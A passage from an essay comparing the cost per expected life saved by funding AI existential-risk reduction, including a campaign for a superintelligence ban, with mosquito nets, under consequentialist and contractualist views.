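Other estimates are far less favourable. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an older model of existential risks in general, assumes that spending $1 billion every year for a century would lower the risk over that century from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which amounts to $100 billion per basis point. The model's average result is $9,200 for each year of life saved, or about $370,000 per person if people have 40 years left on average.

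Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They project that a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion would lower the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their best guess is 0.5. Most of the money would go towards pandemic precautions, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. To save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's programmes do, that $10 billion would have to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by roughly 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points.

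| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere | Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,600 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Government precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $8 billion to $40 billion | $16,000 to $80,000 |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | Existential risks in general | $100 billion | $60,000 to $1 million |
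| GiveWell | Aid | | $3,500 to $5,500 |

The costs per life saved from AI and other catastrophes are converted from other measures, and they count only people alive today. Counting future generations would make preventing extinction look much more cost-effective.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that the American government should pay for the precautions they propose, although these cost 3 to 15 times as much per life saved as mosquito nets. They compare the cost with what Americans will pay to avoid dying, which the US Department of Transportation puts at $7 million or more per life saved. A donor who could give to malaria control instead has to compare it with the cost of nets. NunoSempere illustrates the difference with a pair of headphones that would be worth at least $6,000 to him. He would pay that much if he had no other option, but he shouldn't, because excellent headphones cost less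 than $500.

### The number that decides the ranking

The highest price for a basis point in the table is more than 50,000 times the lowest. By comparison, lowering *w* from 1 to 0.25 can reduce the moral cost by at most three-quarters, and lowering *p* from 20 to 2 percent makes the bystander's part ten times as large. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how much a dollar of prevention lowers the risk.

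Estimates of the value of AI safety work can easily go wrong. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a student estimated the value of a career in AI safety using a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, which he attributed to a group of forecasters. A member of the group then pointed out that its published estimate was 25 percent. Because the value of the career is roughly proportional to the risk, this mistake alone could change the answer by a factor of 33. The student also assumed that each doubling of safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent, and admitted that nobody has measured this.

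A 2023 model by Rethink Priorities also accounts for the possibility that a project does nothing or backfires. It compares mosquito nets with 12 invented projects for reducing existential risk, each costing $100 million, and counts the people who will live over the next 120 to 180 years. Nets save about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. The worst project saves 13, because it has only a 20 percent chance of having any effect and, if it does, a 45 percent chance of raising the risk. The best project saves 844, excluding three that the model's author considers implausible.

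In that model, a project is about ten times as good as nets if it lowers the risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. But that is an average that includes many failures. If a donor is even slightly averse to wasting money or making the world worse, all the projects with a 45 percent chance of backfiring come out worse than doing nothing. A campaign to charge developers could also backfire, for instance by driving their work to a less careful country.

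Most of these estimates are for spending by donors or governments alone. If NunoSempere is right, a donor can save lives at a lower cost than mosquito nets do by paying researchers directly, and doesn't need to make anyone else pay. If Shulman and Thornley are right that prevention costs $16,000 to $80,000 per life, and AI precautions cost about the same as the rest, a donor who wants to do better than nets must get developers to pay most of the cost. The donor would need a leverage of about 3 at $16,000 per life, about 15 at $80,000, and 67 at $370,000.

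Making developers pay therefore matters most to donors who think AI risk is real but expensive to reduce. Donors who think prevention is cheap would choose it over aid anyway, and those who think it is nearly impossible should choose aid regardless of who pays for prevention.

### A real campaign and its chance of success

The campaign group ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give the group a real chance of achieving this within a few years. Another version of the plan was titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One reader complained that the only argument for the 10 percent was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling".

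The group has made some progress in Britain. According to a favourable evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, about three full-time advisers got 125 politicians to sign a statement within 16 months on extinction risk and the need for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a lot for such a small team, but signing a statement is much easier than voting for a ban, and an effective ban would also need the agreement of the United States and China.

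Suppose the campaign lasts four years and costs $200 million, and that a ban would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million expected lives. With a 10 percent chance of success, the campaign costs its donors $25 per expected life saved. To match mosquito nets, which cost $5,500 per life saved, it would need only a 0.045 percent chance of success, or about 1 in 2,200. If the 10 percent estimate is a gut feeling, it could be 200 times too high and the campaign would still cost less per expected life saved than mosquito nets.

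Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will get a different answer. If the ban would lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it would save 80,000 expected lives, and the campaign would need a 45 percent chance of success. Donors may therefore disagree about ControlAI because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Even on the favourable assumption, a ban could be poor value once other people's losses count. Suppose it cost the developers' owners $1 trillion, roughly what investors thought Anthropic alone was worth in late 2026. At full weight, that is $12,500 for each of the 80 million lives, more than twice the cost of saving a life with nets, so the ban would be worse value even if it were certain to succeed. If losses to the liable count for a quarter as much, the figure falls to $3,125 and the break-even chance is about 0.1 percent. Whether the ban ranks above nets therefore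 depends on the discount, but the discount applies only if the owners are liable for their losses, and many of them may not be.

A ban could delay new medicines, and the simplest way to account for the resulting deaths is to subtract them from *H*. If a ten-year ban led to 6 million such deaths, it would save a net 74 million lives instead of 80 million.

A donor comparing *b*, *p* and *H* across causes also needs to know who estimated them. Coefficient Giving, which funds both aid and work on AI, has to assume success rates for its policy grants, and says GiveWell might be more sceptical of those assumptions. When it compared the two organisations' methods in 2022, the same grants came out 18 percent more cost-effective under its own. That gap is small, but both organisations could assess those grants. Two honest estimates of a campaign's chance of banning superintelligence could easily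 differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Aid against wrongful harm

A lot of global health work addresses harm that people do, although comparing AI risk with malaria makes it seem as if only AI risk involves wrongdoers. Paint makers poison children by continuing to use lead, cigarette companies sell addictive products in poor countries, and criminals sell fake malaria drugs that contain too little medicine to work. Campaigners against these harms can have the same leverage as campaigners against AI developers and as good a claim to the discount, and they often know much more about what works.

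GiveWell already makes some grants that promote policy change, so donors who rely on it can fund more than nets and medicine. Governments may also be liable for some deaths from natural causes. A government that broke a duty to fund malaria control seems to be in much the same position as the landowner who refused to stop the storm's boulder. A campaign to restore the funding might then qualify for a discount too, though why each taxpayer should share the government's liability is less clear.

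Some work on AI risk, however, makes no wrongdoer pay. A donor who funds a doctoral student to study how AI models work bears the cost of prevention, just as a donor who buys bed nets does. A donor also cannot shift much of the cost if the danger comes from a criminal gang with no assets or from a developer in a country whose courts will not act. The cost to the donor therefore depends on whether the donor can make a liable party pay, which is possible for some AI risks and some diseases but not others.

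### What consequentialists would count

Impartial consequentialists judge actions by how much good they do for everyone, so they set *w* at 1. In their view, a developer's wrongdoing does not make its shareholders' losses matter less. Making the developer pay may still deter others, but that benefit is future harm averted, so it belongs in *H*.

Leverage still has value to a consequentialist when *w* is set at 1, because the formula counts all dollars equally even though some would have done more good than others. A donor's $5,500 could have bought enough nets to save a life, while most of the shareholders' money would have gone on other things. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate is that Americans will pay $11.8 million to avoid one expected death among them. By that measure, a dollar spent on nets does more than 2,000 times as much good as a dollar that an average American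 spends on herself.

In the original illustration, the $2 million campaign saves 2,000 people, while the same money spent on nets could have saved about 360. The developers' expected loss of $20 million is equivalent to fewer than two further lives. If these numbers are right, a consequentialist should strongly favour the campaign. She should equally favour making taxpayers fund malaria control, and choose between the two according to which saves more people per donated dollar.

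### Whose claim is strongest?

Contractualists ask whether one can justify an action to each person it affects. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician who is getting painful electric shocks from equipment that is broadcasting a World Cup match. Rescuing him would briefly interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks one should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, and their small objections do not add up to a large one.

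Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* extends this reasoning to risk and concludes that donors should generally prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, to work on existential risk. The argument rests on cases like one in which Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everybody else's. Helping the 200 would save two people on average, while helping Amy would save half a person. But Amy has far more to gain than any one of the others, so on this view the rescuer should probably help her.

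A child at risk of malaria is supposed to be like Amy. GiveWell puts the price of a net at about $6, so $5,500 buys roughly 900. Reid describes a recent campaign in which 16 million nets were enough for 27 million people. At that rate, 900 nets protect about 1,500 people, one of whom would otherwise have died, so each person's chance of dying falls by about 1 in 1,500. It falls by more for young children, who are in the greatest danger. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 expected lives, but it reduces each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 10,000, which is less than a net does for someone who gets one.

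On these figures, work on AI risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by about six or seven basis points to benefit each person as much as a bed net does. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work is the better choice if the danger is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough. At the prices in NunoSempere's estimate, $100 million would lower the chance of extinction by between 0.1 and 56 basis points, so a contractualist might favor either AI work or bed nets.

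The size of the donation matters in a way it does not for consequentialists. A donor with $6 can give somebody a bed net that lowers their chance of death by about 1 in 1,500. The same $6 spent on AI risk would give each of 8 billion people a benefit too small to notice, even if the research were extremely cost-effective. It is odd that a million small donors should all choose nets when one donor with the same total should choose AI research. Perhaps the small donors should consider what they can do together.

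Donations for malaria nets raise a similar problem. When someone donates $6, nobody knows who will get the net, and if we count everybody in the region who might have got it, each person's gain is also minute. Rethink Priorities accepts that individual gains may be fairly small for this reason, but argues that they are still much larger than those from work on existential risk. This claim seems more plausible for a large donation than for $6.

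Under contractualism, the victims of injustice do not automatically come first, either. Suppose that Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow, agonising death. Bill owes Ann a window, but Rethink Priorities argues that he should save Carl. Similarly, people wrongfully endangered by AI developers have no automatic priority over those at risk from mosquitoes.

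Contractualists may still support making developers pay, because a company would find it hard to justify a rule that lets it keep the profits from endangering people while somebody else pays to protect them. But a taxpayer who owes 67 cents for malaria control has hardly any complaint, and contractualists do not add such complaints together into a $100 million objection. They may therefore see even less wrong with charging taxpayers than the formula suggests, and the formula's *N* is a poor measure of what matters to them.

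### How much a bystander has to give

If bystanders may refuse to make large sacrifices for strangers, making developers pay for a rescue could turn it from optional to required, because the bystanders would give up less. Making taxpayers pay could have the same effect, since it doesn't depend on whether the person who pays has done wrong.

The philosopher Theron Pummer argues in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that even when someone may refuse to make a large sacrifice to save others, she can act wrongly by making it and saving fewer people than the same sacrifice could have saved. For example, a donor may be free to keep $5,500. But if she is going to give it away, and could use it to save either one person or five, she needs a good reason to save only one.

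In the original illustration, $5,500 saves one person if spent on nets, and between five and six on average if contributed to the campaign. If the donor trusts those numbers and the campaign treats others fairly, Pummer's reasoning counts strongly in favour of the campaign. She might still reasonably hesitate, because the campaign has a four-in-five chance of saving nobody. How much that should matter to her is a separate dispute about risk.

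The rescuer also can't settle the matter by comparing her own costs. Other people's losses don't make the rescue more demanding for her, but she must still be able to justify imposing them.

Over a lifetime, a donor will have far more chances to rescue people than she can take. Pummer thinks the sacrifices she has already made can affect what morality still requires of her. Someone who has given away half her income for decades may therefore be free to ignore both a malaria appeal and a campaign to reduce AI risk, even if she could save a life through either for $1,000.
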